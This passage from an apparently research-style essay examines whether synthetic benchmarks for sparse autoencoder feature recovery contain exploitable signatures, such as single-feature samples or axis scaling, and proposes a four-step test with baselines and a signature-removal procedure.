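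On Gemma, TopK's frozen baselines scored about as well as the fully trained version. The paper concludes from this that TopK's synthetic success is an artifact of the simplified setup, but the comparison shows only that the scores cannot distinguish these SAEs well. It does not show how many true features TopK found.

The number of active features matters too. Cui and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and confirmed that their SAEs generally recovered all the features only when the features were extremely sparse. As the planted features became rarer, each learned direction responded to fewer of them. One would expect this if recovery depended on samples with a single active feature, but mixtures are also easier to separate when fewer features are active.

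*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* shows that features can be recovered without samples that contain only one feature. Each sample was the sum of three features, drawn with replacement from 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions. The same feature would be drawn three times in only about one in 17 million samples, yet the paper's training algorithm recovered nearly all the features from 100,000 samples.

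This is good evidence that an SAE can separate mixtures, but the data still have a pattern that a simpler method might use. All three features contribute equally. By calculation, two samples that share a feature have an inner product nearly four times the typical value for samples that share none. A clustering method that connects similar samples might therefore also work and would be a useful baseline.

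Correlated features do not always cause failure. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with a full-sized dictionary recovered two correlated features perfectly, whether they tended to occur together or apart. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a similar summary of earlier toy studies, in which ordinary SAEs generally learned the planted features under favourable conditions but failed in specific ways when some features depended on others.

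In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) ran the experiment most like standardizing causal data. They combined two of 16 random directions at a time in eight dimensions, then stretched the space by different amounts along different axes, with the largest scale factor 100 times the smallest. The stretching can be undone exactly, so it neither adds nor removes information.

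| How the factors were generated | Recovery with the scaling left in | Recovery with the scaling removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scaling | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Directly in the output coordinates | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Recovery here is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. A rough calculation gives about 0.5 for 16 random guesses, so the wrong coordinates reduced recovery to around chance. Much of this drop comes from using squared error. When one axis is 100 times larger than another, equal errors before scaling count 10,000 times as much along the larger axis, so fitting the smaller one does little to reduce the SAE's total error.

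Removing the scale therefore does not always help. The SAEs did best in the coordinates the generator had used to draw its random directions. Most toy generators supply those coordinates, but a user with a real network does not know which coordinates suit its features.

### Whether rankings change with the data

A benchmark can overstate or understate every method's performance and still rank the methods correctly. To test whether the ranking holds, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied one property of SynthSAEBench at a time: the overlap between directions, the strength and complexity of correlations, the overall activation probability, the spread of strengths, and the depth of the feature hierarchy. Matryoshka generally stayed best at recovering features, and Matching Pursuit at reconstruction.

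The exception was the spread of strengths. As each feature's strength became more variable, all the SAEs found the directions more accurately but became worse at detecting when a feature was active. The paper suggests that strong activations make a direction stand out, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference. Under the largest spreads, the standard SAE with a simple sparsity penalty recovered the directions best, so changing this one property of the data changed which method won.

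Training procedure may matter even more. On the same benchmark, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found Matryoshka the worst of the four methods it tested, with an average best-match similarity (MMCS) of 0.31 to 0.38. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, scored 0.64 to 0.83. The studies used different recovery scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed Matryoshka's training to leave fewer directions unused.

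The indirect scores can also mean different things on different data. One benchmark trains a classifier on data where two attributes always occur together. It then measures whether switching off a few SAE directions stops the classifier from using the wrong attribute. Chanin found that, on synthetic data, this benchmark ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

The score's correlation with true feature recovery was 0.65 on the original data, 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, and −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. Each variation used only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so the exact values are unreliable. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a score validated on one generator to work on another.

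None of these ranking tests included PCA, ICA or clustering. The shopping experiment by Kozaczuk and colleagues remains the clearest comparison of all three with an SAE on the same planted features. Liu and Han compared ICA with published SAEs on language models and found that the two methods' directions partly agreed but did not match one to one. Agreement between two methods is some evidence for a direction, but both could be responding to the same regularity in the data.

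### A test modelled on the causal benchmarks

The work on causal graphs suggests a four-step test:

1. Measure the signature in the data.
2. Score a method that uses only this signature, as sortnregress uses only variances to choose a causal order.
3. Remove the signature and keep everything else as similar as possible.
4. Score all the methods again.

No published study appears to have done this in full for toy superposition data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* changed how unequal the frequencies were but had no baseline that relied only on frequency. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed many properties but did not test simple baselines. Kozaczuk and colleagues did test them, but did not isolate a signature.

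Samples with one active feature would be a good first case. A researcher could plant 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1 and no noise, and generate 100,000 samples at each of four activation probabilities. Fixed directions are safer than a trained toy model, which can give misleading results if training stops too early. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), insufficient training made 82 percent of a model's 20 features appear to be in superposition at the highest sparsity, even though its 20 dimensions had room for all of them.

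The generator's settings determine the expected strength of the signature.

| Activation probability | Average number active | Share of non-empty samples with one active feature | Such samples per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 95% | 91 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 58% | 370 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 15% | 147 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The baseline would be a search for duplicate directions. Without noise, it should find nearly every feature at the three lower probabilities but only about 4 percent of them at a probability of 0.1.

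To remove the signature, the researcher would pair up samples that each have a single active feature, then replace each pair with one empty sample and one sample that is the sum of the two activation vectors. Since activations are sums of feature directions, the summed sample is exactly what the generator would have produced with both features active. Every feature keeps its direction, strengths and activation probability.

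This does make the remaining samples denser. At a probability of 0.01, the average number of active features in a non-empty sample rises from 1.6 to 2.2. A control version can separate the two effects by combining only samples that already have at least two active features. The average then rises to 2.0, but all the samples with a single feature remain. (Combining the single-feature samples also correlates the features slightly, by about 0.004 for each pair.)

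The researcher should retune each SAE's sparsity on every version. Otherwise, a drop could simply mean that the old setting no longer suits the data.

| Result after removing single-feature samples | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The baseline fails but the SAE still recovers the features | The SAE can separate mixtures |
| Both fail, but the SAE does well on the control version | The SAE depended on single-feature samples |
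| The SAE fails on both versions | Denser samples may explain the failure |
| The SAEs change rank, but not on the control version | The original ranking partly reflected how well each SAE used single-feature samples |
| The baseline still succeeds | The removal did not work |

At a probability of 0.1 there is almost nothing to remove, so the scores should hardly change. But ten active features in 50 dimensions may be too many for any of the methods, and we would learn little from scores that stayed near zero. Training a classifier on the true labels, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, would help show whether the features are still detectable.
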